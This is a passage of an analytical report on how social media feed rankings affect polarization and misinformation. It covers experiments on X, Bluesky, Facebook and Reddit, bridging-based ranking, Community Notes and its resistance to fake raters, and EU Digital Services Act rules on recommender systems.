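| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
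| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The intervals around the day-after estimates nearly reach zero, so the lasting effect could be very small. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments and the answers to questions in the feed were similar. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

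Adding a few hostile posts changed people's feelings toward their opponents about as much as removing nearly all of them did. This may be because the extension chose the added posts from the most hostile ones available. It may also be easier to make people dislike their opponents than to undo that dislike, but the intervals are too wide to tell.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-degree changes with three years or more of the usual growth in hostility between American parties. This comparison shows how large the effect is but not how long it lasts, since they measured it after one day. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the final survey. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025) that the duration of the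 effects and their influence on voting were unclear. He also noted that the participants used X in a browser and had agreed to install the extension, so they may not resemble other users.

The sample also excluded people whose feeds contained less than 5% political content, about a quarter of those screened. Their feeds would have contained fewer hostile posts to begin with, so the average effect across all of X would probably be smaller. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the study helps explain the earlier null results. In his view, changing which side's posts people see often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect.

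It is uncertain how much engagement the platform would lose. Neither experiment significantly changed how often people visited, liked or reposted. The researchers conclude that any effect on engagement would be small, but their figures don't rule out a large one. Among people whose hostile posts moved down, the repost rate was 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and the like rate was 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. If those differences were real, the change would reduce X's repost rate by more than a third and its like rate by about a sixth.

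The system can also keep people from learning accurate information, because it detects hostility whether or not the hostility is justified. An angry post that accurately describes how a politician tried to stop votes from being counted could show dislike of the other party, distrust, unwillingness to cooperate and a wish to avoid its supporters. Because the post shows four of the eight attitudes, users would no longer see it, just as they would no longer see posts that made up the same story.

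### Making likes depend on replies

Li and Gao would change how the ranking combines predicted reactions and leave the content of posts alone. In a weighted sum, one kind of reaction can make up for another at a fixed rate. Under X's 2023 weights, raising the predicted chance of a like by 27 percentage points added as much to a post's score as raising the predicted chance of a reply by one point. A post could therefore rank well because of its predicted likes and reposts, even if its predicted chance of a reply was close to zero.

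They treat likes and reposts, which take one click, as fast reactions. Replies and quotes take reading and writing, so they treat these as slow, thoughtful ones. Their solution multiplies the usual score, $S$, by a gate that depends on the slow part:

$$S_{\text{gated}} = S \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_{\text{slow}} - \theta)/c}}$$

Here $S_{\text{slow}}$ is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, $\theta$ is the threshold and $c$ sets how gradually the gate opens. In the main test, $\theta$ was 1 and $c$ was 0.5. A post at the threshold keeps half its score, one far above it keeps nearly all, and one far below it keeps little.

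Suppose two posts both score 1.0 under the weighted sum, but replies and quotes supply 0.2 of the first score and 0.9 of the second. The gate reduces the first score to 0.17 and the second to 0.45, so the posts no longer tie.

In the simulation, low-credibility sources lost exposure because their posts drew a smaller proportion of replies. Among real posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the combined replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts and 46.4% on high-credibility ones. The gate cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by a relative 5.0% with a threshold of 1 and 8.1% with a threshold of 2. Judging by these figures, their share fell from about 44% in this specially balanced sample to about 42% and 40%, respectively.

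Changing the weights worked much less well than the gate. Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations, and 74.3% of them widened the gap in favour of low-credibility posts. Only 1% narrowed it even half as much as the gate did. Setting the weights for likes and reposts to zero narrowed it 6.9% as much. The best combination, which put all the weight on quotes, narrowed it 74.6% as much but would produce a very different feed. Among combinations that kept the order of posts close to the original, the best narrowed it 24.3% as much.

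In this simulation, halving the reply weight also widened the gap slightly, giving low-credibility sources a little more exposure. This creates a tradeoff for platforms, because a lower reply weight makes ragebait less profitable.

### Are replies thoughtful?

The gate rewards thought only if replies are thoughtful, and the earlier example suggests it can reward provocation instead. Under the 2023 weights, the provocative Post B outscored the pleasant Post A by about three to one. With the gate, B scores 0.100 and A scores 0.018, a ratio of more than five to one. A platform would have to adjust the threshold to its own predictions, but B's lead would grow at any threshold because B gets more of the reaction that opens the gate.

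Evidence from real users also counts against the premise that reactions that take more effort are more thoughtful. On X, people's replies had almost no relation to their values, unlike their likes and reposts. When Facebook gave comments more weight, posts that drew long arguments benefited.

Li and Gao's data give their view some support, since posts with angry or disgusted language drew slightly more reposts relative to replies than other posts did. They also tried three other ways of dividing the reactions into fast and slow, and the gate reduced exposure to low-credibility sources each time. So the result could hold even if replies aren't thoughtful, because low-credibility sources currently attract relatively few of them. Those sources could adapt by writing posts that start arguments.

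The gate doesn't identify false claims either, and Li and Gao say they don't offer it as a misinformation detector. A language model rated 400 posts without information about their sources' credibility, and the gate demoted those rated misleading slightly less than the others. Li and Gao then examined 851 posts with Community Notes, fact-checks that X's users write. These posts, most of them misleading, also relied less on fast reactions than similar posts did. Perhaps false claims provoke people to reply with corrections, which the gate would count in the claims' favour.

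It may be worth combining the gate with a classifier that reads the text. At full strength, a classifier trained on the 400 rated posts undid the gate's effect on posts that relied on fast reactions. At a low weight, it demoted misleading posts more than others and kept most of the gate's effect. The low-weight result is promising, but 400 posts from one election are too few to show that the combination would work on new subjects.

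Another weakness is that the gate left the top tenth of posts unchanged and mostly reordered those in the middle. The simulation gives each post exposure in proportion to its score, so posts in the middle still get some exposure. A real feed picks a few dozen posts from more than a thousand candidates, and most people see only the first few of those. If the top of each user's list stayed the same, the gate would change very little of what users saw.

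Li and Gao expect the gate to be harder to manipulate than a weighted sum, because fake replies cost more than fake likes. But StratCom's researchers bought thousands of comments for very little money, and language models can now vary the wording.

### Asking people and rating sources

A platform can ask people what they thought of a post instead of guessing which reactions are thoughtful. YouTube says it asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and uses their answers to train a model that predicts how others would rate them. Facebook announced in 2019 that it was asking users which posts were worth their time and would use the answers in its ranking.

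A platform can add the predicted survey answer to the weighted sum like any other reaction. Suppose an answer counts as +1 if the user wants more posts of a certain kind, −1 if they want fewer and 0 if they have no preference, and the model predicts an average answer of 0.4 for Post A and −0.2 for Post B. With a weight of 0.5 for the survey, A's score rises from 0.1375 to 0.3375 and B's falls from 0.43 to 0.33. The pleasant post, A, now ranks just above B, without any change to the reply weight.

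Getting enough survey answers is difficult. The X experiment put short surveys in people's feeds but limited their number to avoid tiring participants. Over ten days, these paid volunteers answered about 25 to 28 surveys of one or two questions each while seeing an average of 158 posts a day, or fewer than two surveys per hundred posts. Ordinary users would probably answer less often. The model therefore has to predict nearly every answer, and if busy or private people ignore surveys, its predictions will mostly reflect the tastes of those who respond.

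Surveys have an advantage against forged popularity because the platform chooses whom to ask, as it does when it tests a suspicious post on a random sample of users. A seller with 5,000 accounts can't make the platform choose them, although any bots it does ask may be more likely to answer than people are.

Ranking by stated preferences can also narrow what people see. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts this way, users saw fewer posts from their political opponents. The wording of the question put to users would matter too, because someone might not want more posts about a war but still agree that a report from it was worth reading.

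A platform can also judge quality without asking the reader. Facebook has demoted sources that repeatedly post misinformation, and X runs classifiers that check whether posts break its safety rules or other policies. Source ratings don't depend on anyone's reactions, so they resist both ragebait and bought likes. But they cover only a small share of what people read. A new local newspaper would have no record to judge, and an established one would keep its rating even when it published a mistake.

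### Counting reactions per view

Dividing a post's reactions by its views addresses a different problem, the early lead a post gets when the platform happens to show it to more people. *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (Gaffney et al., 2026) registers a test of this idea on Graze Trending News, a Bluesky feed.

If posts are ranked by their raw reaction rate, a post with one like from ten views (10%) beats a post with 50 likes from 1,000 views (5%), although one like is very weak evidence. The researchers therefore smooth the rate by adding imaginary views to each post, along with the average number of reactions for that many views. For illustration, the table assumes an average of two reactions per 100 views, with light smoothing adding 10 views and heavy smoothing adding 100.

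| Post | Reactions | Views | Plain rate | Light smoothing | Heavy smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established post | 50 | 1,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| New post with one like | 1 | 10 | 10.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| New post with five bought likes | 5 | 15 | 33.3% | 20.8% | 6.1% |

Heavy smoothing stops one lucky like from putting a new post ahead, but also makes it harder for a good new post to rise quickly. It doesn't stop the forger in the last row, whose five bought likes, each with a view, still beat 50 genuine ones from 1,000 people. Because a few likes matter so much under this rule, it could make fake engagement cheaper unless the platform gives less weight to suspicious accounts.

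The trial compares the feed's existing interaction-based rule with two others, one using a lightly smoothed rate and the other a heavily smoothed rate. As in the music experiment, the researchers use parallel worlds, running each rule in three separate groups to see whether the same posts succeed every time. They expected about 9,000 users, or 1,000 per group. About 170 posts enter the feed every hour, and each leaves within 48 hours, so the researchers can compare many short contests.

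They measure a post's quality by its reactions per view in a separate chronological feed, which avoids using reactions that the tested ranking helped produce. But by this measure, a post that infuriates everyone who sees it would count as excellent. The trial can therefore show whether a ranking gives similar posts similar chances, but not whether it promotes posts worth reading.

Gaffney and colleagues expect a trade-off, because a rule that spreads exposure among more posts may also make a post's success less predictable. Early reactions from a few people can quickly change the order of posts. They planned to run the new rankings from 23 June to 23 September 2026, and the registration contains no results yet.

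### Classifier errors, and who loses exposure

The Bluesky and X experiments both depend on software that labels posts, and that software sometimes makes obvious mistakes. For example, Perspective labelled a post toxic that was full of swearing but expressed delight that somebody had improved the design of a computer program. The diversified feed would not have demoted that post, because the penalty applied only to political and social posts, but it might have demoted a similar post about an election result. Communities that swear more will lose more exposure if a classifier mistakes swearing for hostility.

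Brady and colleagues also used Perspective to measure how toxic their feeds were. A feed that demotes posts Perspective rates as toxic will appear less toxic when measured with Perspective, even if readers disagree with its labels. The X experiment avoids this problem for its main result because it asked people how they felt.

Checking labels against human judgement can change a study's results. Brady's team found that its original classifier for posts about social groups agreed with human coders only 62% of the time, in samples where guessing would get about half right. They replaced it with a language model that scored 80%, and the engagement feed then appeared to amplify such posts more than they had thought. But the 80% may be too high, because the researchers included some of the test posts as examples in the model's instructions.

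Labeling errors usually make a design less effective, and they can also make it politically biased if they affect one party more than the other. In the X experiment, GPT-3.5 classed 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds. Demoting all of these posts would therefore affect a larger share of the political content in Republicans' feeds. Republicans may have been seeing more hostile posts, or GPT-3.5 may have been more prone to mislabel right-wing language as hostile. A platform could investigate by asking people from both parties to label the same posts with the authors' names hidden. Even accurate labels could reduce one party's exposure more than the other's, and its supporters might reasonably want to see evidence that the labels are accurate.

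Authors gain or lose exposure under the other rules too. The diversified feed helps people who post occasionally, but the published definition of a frequent poster makes no exception for news organisations. A newspaper that posts 40 political stories a day would exceed the limit, as would a reporter who covers a protest minute by minute. Since news outlets supplied more than a quarter of the posts in X's chronological feed, the penalty could remove a lot of useful information. A platform could raise the limit for outlets with a good record, but it would then have to decide which ones qualify.

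Li and Gao's gate would probably help people who are already prominent. In their data, posts drew relatively more replies when the author had many followers or had paid for verification, and short posts drew relatively fewer. A photograph or joke that many people enjoy but have nothing to say about might also draw relatively few replies, so an unknown photographer could lose exposure under the gate without having misled or angered anyone.

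## Does promoting posts that appeal across political divides work?

Bridging-based ranking favours posts approved of by groups that usually disagree, so support from one political camp isn't enough for a post to do well. A gate, a survey or a rate per view changes how much each reaction counts, but doesn't account for whether the people reacting usually agree with each other. Under those methods, a post can still do well because one camp loves it.

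Aviv Ovadya, then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, set out the idea in a blog post, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), and expanded it that May into a report, *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022). He was mainly concerned with incentives. Attention brings money and power, so a ranking that rewards division helps divisive politicians and journalists succeed. He wanted platforms to reward posts that get positive reactions from a varied audience, even on divisive subjects. This differs from showing people more posts by their opponents, which Ovadya notes can increase polarization.

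One simple version ranks each item by its approval in the group that likes it least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls this the max-min approach. In one example, 80% of users belong to group 1 and 20% to group 2.

| | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Average approval | Approval in the less approving group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 10% |
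| Post B | 55% | 50% | 54% | 50% |

Ranking by average approval puts Post A first with a score of 74 (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10), because group 1 is four times as large as group 2 and has more weight in the average. The max-min rule puts Post B first because its lowest approval in either group is 50, compared with 10 for Post A, even though most users prefer A.

The rule also changes what someone faking approvals has to do. Suppose 1,000 people have rated both posts, 800 of them in group 1. If A's author buys 10,000 approvals from accounts that the system places in group 1, A still scores 10%. But about 160 approvals from accounts placed in group 2 would move A ahead of B. Because so few are needed, the protection depends almost entirely on how hard it is to pass for a member of the other group.

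### How Community Notes chooses which notes to show

Community Notes, X's system for fact-checks written by users, is the main deployed example of bridging. Meta, TikTok and Google have since adopted similar systems. Community Notes selects which notes to display under posts but doesn't rank the posts themselves, so it tests the bridging rule but not its use in ranking a feed.

Contributors rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the model that X uses to explain these ratings:

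$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the model's predicted rating of note $n$ by user $u$. The average rating is $\mu$, and $i_u$ is how generous this user tends to be. The user's viewpoint is $f_u$ and the note's is $f_n$, so their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after the model has accounted for the other terms. X displays a note only if $i_n$ is above 0.40.

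The system uses only the ratings, with no information about anyone's politics. It looks for the values that best reproduce those ratings, while penalizing large values. Two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways end up with opposite viewpoints. In practice, this single viewpoint dimension usually corresponds to left and right.

For example, 20 people rate a note. Seventeen have a viewpoint of +0.5 and call it helpful, and three have a viewpoint of −0.5 and call it not helpful. Under the majority rule that X used until February 2022, the note would pass, since 85% found it helpful and the rule required 84%. The new model instead draws a straight line through the ratings, from 0 at −0.5 to 1 at +0.5, and estimates that someone in the middle would give the note 0.5. If the average rating $\mu$ is 0.2 and these raters are neither generous nor harsh, the note's helpfulness is 0.3,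 which is too low. If the three dissenters had also called it helpful, the line would be flat at 1 and the helpfulness would be 0.8. (The real figures would be somewhat different because of the penalty.)

### What changed when X dropped majority voting

The switch also seems to have changed how contributors behave. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after X made the switch on 28 February 2022. Contributors' estimated viewpoints gradually became less divided into two camps. A score for how neatly their ratings of each other split them into opposing sides fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of hostile interactions rose from 32% to 39%.

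This may be a side effect of another X rule, which requires new contributors to build a record of ratings that match each note's eventual outcome before they can write notes. Bertani and colleagues suggest that pointing out a flaw in a bad note takes less work than checking the sources of a good one.

Whether the notes got better is less clear. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 notes, and those written after the switch scored 28.8 on average, compared with 15.5 for the earlier ones. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the model's estimates of helpfulness did not change. The study also had no control group, and the number of contributors was growing at the time. The findings on partisanship held when the researchers looked only at people who had contributed in both periods, so newcomers are less likely to explain them.

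### Most notes never appear, and the rest appear late

Bridging reduces coverage because a note has to wait for approval from both sides. By late January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes. According to Selvam and colleagues, X had rated 7.9% of them helpful and 4.0% not helpful, while the other 88.1% still needed more ratings.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proportion of notes rated helpful peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and had fallen to 8.2% by May 2025. Meta publishes only about 6% of the notes its users write. Contributors are also giving up sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. People whose notes never appear are less likely to continue, so publishing so few notes may be reducing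 the number of new ones written.

When a note appears, it takes 26 hours on average, while the half-life of reposts on X is about six hours. If reposting kept halving at that rate, about 95% of a post's reposts would have happened before a note with the average delay appeared. Posts with a displayed note get fewer reposts afterwards, and the people who wrote them are more likely to delete them, but by then most of the audience has already seen them. Bertani and colleagues add that the most polarizing posts seem less likely to get a note that both sides accept, so the system may be weakest on the most divisive subjects.

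A bridging feed doesn't have to be this slow. Platforms could predict each group's approval of a new post, as they already predict likes. A feed also has to put something at the top, so it can use the best score available, while Community Notes shows a note only after it passes a fixed threshold. But the predictions would depend on past reactions, so forged reactions could still distort them.

### Can organised raters fake agreement?

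It is easier to block agreement than to create it. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. Even when everyone rated honestly, the system left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in every simulation with a realistic number of ratings. The figure was 1.3% in an idealised run where everyone rated every note, so much of the failure probably comes from a shortage of ratings.

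The researchers then added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with the outcome, and this worked well while saboteurs were rare. But once about 12% of raters consistently behaved this way, they shifted the outcomes so much that the filter no longer removed them, and every published note was unhelpful. These saboteurs didn't coordinate. Groups that targeted notes from one side could suppress helpful ones if they made up 5% to 20% of raters.

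Twelve per cent is 1,290 of the simulated raters, all of them persistent. An outside operator might struggle to recruit that share of X's contributors, but a motivated political movement might manage it without paying anyone. The simulation also assumes that saboteurs can tell which notes are good, which would be harder in practice.

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which someone who controls several accounts tries to get a poor note published. The model infers viewpoints from past ratings, so these accounts can appear to belong to people who disagree. When they all support the same note, the system may count this as genuine agreement across a divide.

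The researchers used X's data to estimate how many extra ratings would push recent notes over the threshold. Up to 10.7% of notes of below-median quality would have needed fewer than ten. That share falls to 7.0% if the fake accounts can take on only the range of viewpoints they reached in the simulation. None of the notes that X had already labeled "not helpful" could have passed with fewer than ten extra ratings.

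These figures apply only to the core model. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, checks whether a note would still do well without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. After the study, X added a check that compares a note's overall score with its score among contributors X had asked to rate it. If the gap is too large, the note doesn't appear. This uses the same principle as testing a suspicious post on a random sample of users.

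The researchers estimate that without these safeguards, manipulating one note would cost about $30 for ten accounts. That is roughly $3 per rating, more than a thousand times what StratCom's researchers paid for a like or a comment. Most of the cost comes from X's requirement that contributors verify a phone number, so a platform that copied the bridging formula without the phone check would lose much of the protection. If X accepted ratings only from a random 1% of contributors, the cost would rise a hundredfold, to about $3,000. Four of the study's researchers work on Community Notes at X's parent company, so they know the system well but also have an interest in showing that it can be fixed.

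Bridging makes forgery harder, because an operator needs accounts with convincing histories on both sides of the political divide. But the operator doesn't need many of these accounts, so a platform would still need other defences, such as penalties on reactions that arrive together.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test of related ideas in real feeds is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose results Stray and colleagues released in March 2026. They contacted more than 250,000 Americans to find 9,386 who would keep a browser extension installed for at least a week. The extension ran on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 presidential election. It sent the posts at the top of each feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder them, remove some or add others.

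The researchers randomly assigned each person to an unchanged feed or to one of five algorithms, three of which they had chosen through a competition:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if Google's Perspective tool found qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning in the text.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same but also moved down insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage.
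- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political posts with ones that the language model GPT-4o found ideologically surprising, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts on political and social issues with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, with a balance of left, right and centre, on subjects the user already saw.

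The table shows each group's difference from the control group. Polarization and experiences are in standard deviations, and a negative number means less polarization or worse experiences. The last three columns show the change in minutes of use per day. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Polarization | Experiences | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
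| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **−0.22** | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | −0.14 | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | **−0.51** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five together | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **−0.20** | **+0.32** |

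The algorithms reduced affective polarization very slightly. The index used to measure it combined how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends from each. On the 100-degree warmth scale, participants typically rated their own side about 40 degrees warmer than the other, and the algorithms narrowed that gap by about 1.5 degrees. That change alone falls just short of statistical significance, with a 95% interval from a reduction of about 3 degrees to no change. The change in the combined index is significant by the usual test, but the index was one of ten main outcomes, and the result would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing that many.

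About half of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. It is debatable whether this is an improvement, since the usual hope is that people will feel warmer towards the other party. Neither the cooling towards their own party nor the warming towards the other was statistically significant on its own. Stray and colleagues compare their result with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment that moved hostile posts down on X, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party.

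Still, all five estimates point in the same direction, and participants became slightly more trusting of people in general, by 1.7 points out of 100. There was no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Participants did not get better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when their feeds included extra news.

Across the three platforms, use in desktop browsers, the only use measured, fell by about 2%, which could be chance. It rose by about a tenth on X, from a base of three minutes a day, but fell by about 7% on Facebook and a tenth on Reddit. The paper's title claims less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", but engagement held up only on X.

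People reported slightly worse experiences overall when asked whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. The decline came mainly from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Both showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow, and the news in late 2024 may have been gloomy.

Many participants dropped out, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025, though dropout was similar in every group. The new feeds started between early September and late October, so people had used them for three or four months by the final survey, not six.

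### Why the trial doesn't settle the case for bridging

The two algorithms that individually had significant effects demoted toxic posts or added reliable news. *Diverse Approval*, the closest to Ovadya's proposal, had the smallest estimated effect on polarization and cut time on X by about a sixth. Its polarization estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as those of the successful algorithms, and the differences between algorithms may be due to chance. Although two of the trial's algorithms have "bridging" in their names, the trial gives little positive evidence for bridging.

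*Diverse Approval* used GPT-4o-mini to estimate approval instead of counting real people's approval. The model scored from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the system favoured posts whose lower score was highest, much like the max-min rule. The researchers did not systematically check whether real Republicans and Democrats agreed with these scores. They also drew the new posts from a list of news outlets, civil society groups and politicians, which limited what the model could choose.

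For the same reason, the trial doesn't show whether bridging resists fake accounts. Two algorithms scored the wording of posts, two used language models to pick replacements, and one inserted news. Likes from fake accounts would not have changed these scores, but they would not have changed a feed in random order either. Accounts that pose as members of both groups can threaten bridging only when the ranking counts approval from people.

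Judging text creates a different weakness, because a propagandist could ask a language model to rewrite a misleading post in a compassionate, curious tone and add a personal story. *Bridging Systems*, a longer paper by Ovadya and the researcher Luke Thorburn, leaves open what such "bridging-bait" would look like.

In a better test, researchers would ask real users from both parties to rate a random sample of posts. They would then compare feeds that rank each post by its predicted approval in whichever party approves of it less with feeds ranked by average approval. They could also add a few fake raters to a copy of the data to measure how easily such raters could manipulate the ranking, without showing anyone the resulting feeds.

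### Bland posts, buried complaints and fixed groups

The simplest objection is that rewarding approval from both groups could favor posts that have nothing to do with politics. A puppy video with 85% approval in both groups would rank above Post B and nearly any post about politics. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that rewarding diverse approval could fill feeds with cat memes without improving political discussion. One answer is to compare posts only with similar ones, so that a post about immigration competes with others on the same subject. *Diverse Approval* took a similar approach, replacing political posts only with other political posts.

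Moderate or vague posts about immigration still have an advantage. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn insist that bridging should not push everyone towards a uniform centre, and that people can disagree productively. A firm argument can win respect from people who reject its conclusion. But the ranking can reward such posts only if it measures respect, and a like usually means agreement. Asking readers whether a post made its case fairly would be a better measure. Even then, a feed full of posts that both sides accept could leave readers thinking that the country is less divided than it is.

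A more serious objection is that bridging could silence people with a justified complaint. Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, opposed an early version of Ovadya's proposal. Suppose members of group 2 post that the police are mistreating them, and 90% of group 2 but only 10% of group 1 approve of the post. The max-min rule gives it a score of 10%, far below Post B. Many reforms began as demands that most people disliked, and some of those demands would never have spread if they had needed approval from the people they criticised.

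But ranking by average approval would not help group 2 much either. The complaint would score 26%, compared with 74% for Post A, which group 1 loves and group 2 hates. Under the max-min rule, both score 10%. Bridging therefore removes the majority's advantage without giving the minority a way to be heard. An engagement-based feed might spread the complaint further, because group 1 would post furious replies.

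Ovadya accepts that heavy-handed bridging could hamper activism, and wants research on how to tell constructive from destructive conflict. He also argues that no ranking is neutral, so bridging shouldn't have to meet a standard that engagement-based ranking fails. That is fair, but the harm to activism still has to be weighed against the harms of engagement-based ranking. A platform could limit the damage by making bridging only one part of the score and not applying it to posts from accounts a user follows. Group 2's complaint would then still reach group 2's followers, though few people in group 1 would see it.

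The choice of groups matters as much as the ranking rule. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that two opposing parties can share a prejudice. Suppose 40 of the 200 people in group 2 belong to a religious minority, and a post insults their faith. If 60% of group 1 and 120 of the other 160 people in group 2 approve of the post, it scores 60% in both groups. A ranking based only on the two parties would then treat the insult as common ground and place it above Post B.

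If the platform treated the religious minority as a third group, the post's score would fall to zero. But then 40 people out of 1,000 could block any post they disliked, and each additional group would gain the same power. With enough groups, almost nothing would pass except uncontroversial posts like the one about puppies.

Instead of naming groups, platforms can learn them from users' behaviour, as Community Notes does. This approach adapts to countries where the main division isn't between two parties. But X's model represents only one division, and Selvam and colleagues warn that adding more could lead it to treat differences in taste, such as a liking for jokes, as political divides. Manipulators can also infiltrate learned groups, because an account can change its apparent viewpoint by changing how it rates. Fixed groups based on verified information would be harder to infiltrate, but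 users would have to tell the platform their politics or religion, which many would have good reason to refuse.

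## Who should decide what a feed favours, and who can check it?

Whoever chooses the groups in a bridging system decides whose disapproval can hold a post back. Every other ranking involves a similar choice, such as how much weight to give a reply or whether to put the newest posts first. Platforms now make nearly all of these choices. Users could make more of them through custom feeds and other controls, and so could regulators.

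### Leaving it to the platform

The case for letting platforms decide is mostly practical. They have the data, can test a change on a few thousand people before giving it to everyone, and can act fast, as Facebook did with its emergency changes around the 2020 election. Companies that compete for users also have some reason to offer feeds that people like.

But the public often can't tell what a platform has changed, and even the research paper on Facebook's chronological feed left out the emergency changes.

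A company can also use its ranking to sell things, as Twitter did in 2023 when it raised the scores of paying subscribers' posts. Bekavac and Mayer found that this boost no longer runs in the code X released in 2025, but the ranking model still receives the author's subscriber status as an input, and outsiders can't see how much that affects a post's ranking. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues that X may have to label posts boosted by a subscription as advertising.

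Even a well-meaning company has a reason not to improve its feed alone. The alternative rankings tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge cut desktop use of Facebook by about 7%. A platform that adopted one of them could lose that time, and the advertising income from it, to a competitor that didn't.

### Letting users choose

Users know more than a company does about what they value and, unlike the company, don't earn money from their scrolling. Most platforms give them some control, such as a "not interested" button or a chronological tab. Bluesky goes further by letting users write feeds for others to use. Someone who dislikes one ranking can switch to another without leaving the network, so feed writers have to compete for readers.

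Few people seem to use the controls on TikTok. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, criticises the company for reporting how many people use its tools but not whether the tools change what they see. One of these counts, for March 2025, is 2,619,937 users in the EU, or about 1.6% of the EU community of 169 million that TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports for the first half of that year.

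More people choose a different feed when it is easy to find. On X, where the algorithmic and chronological feeds sit side by side, about a quarter of Gauthier and colleagues' participants had been using the chronological one. We can't tell from the Bluesky experiment how popular custom feeds would be, because the researchers assigned them to participants.

Low take-up doesn't prove that people are happy with the default, because those who haven't noticed a problem have no reason to look for a setting that fixes it. Epstein and colleagues found that Democrats on X thought the ranking was mildly in line with their values when it ran against them.

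The buttons may also do little. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that European Commission investigators found that refreshing a TikTok feed helps only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission as explaining that TikTok gives viewing time priority over users' requests to see less of something. If a person presses the button but then watches the next such video to the end, the viewing therefore outweighs their deliberate request.

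Individual choice also does little to reduce the supply of ragebait. Suppose 2% of users turn on a setting that halves the ragebait they see. Total exposure falls by 1%, so the people who write it have almost no reason to stop. If a platform made the same setting the default and 2% of users turned it off, exposure would fall by 49%.

Another weakness of custom feeds is that each feed's author becomes a new gatekeeper. An operator of fake accounts could publish a feed that looks like a neutral selection of local news and slip their own posts into it. Readers could leave if they noticed, but most couldn't check what the feed left out. People might also choose feeds that show only their own side, as happened to some extent when Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted.

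### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms choose how they rank content, but it requires very large ones, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to explain their ranking and deal with its risks. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that these duties include independent audits, and that very large platforms must also meet the lighter duties that apply to smaller services. Five of the DSA's articles matter most for ranking.

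| Article | What it requires | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms must describe the main parameters of their ranking in plain language | A summary doesn't let outsiders reproduce the ranking |
| 34 | Very large platforms must assess the systemic risks they create, including through the design of their recommender systems | The company writes the assessment |
| 35 | They must reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | Companies and regulators can disagree about what is effective |
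| 38 | They must offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling | Users have to know about it and choose it |
| 40 | Regulators can demand an explanation of how the ranking works, and approved researchers can request non-public data on systemic risks | It does not mention source code, although it does not exclude it |

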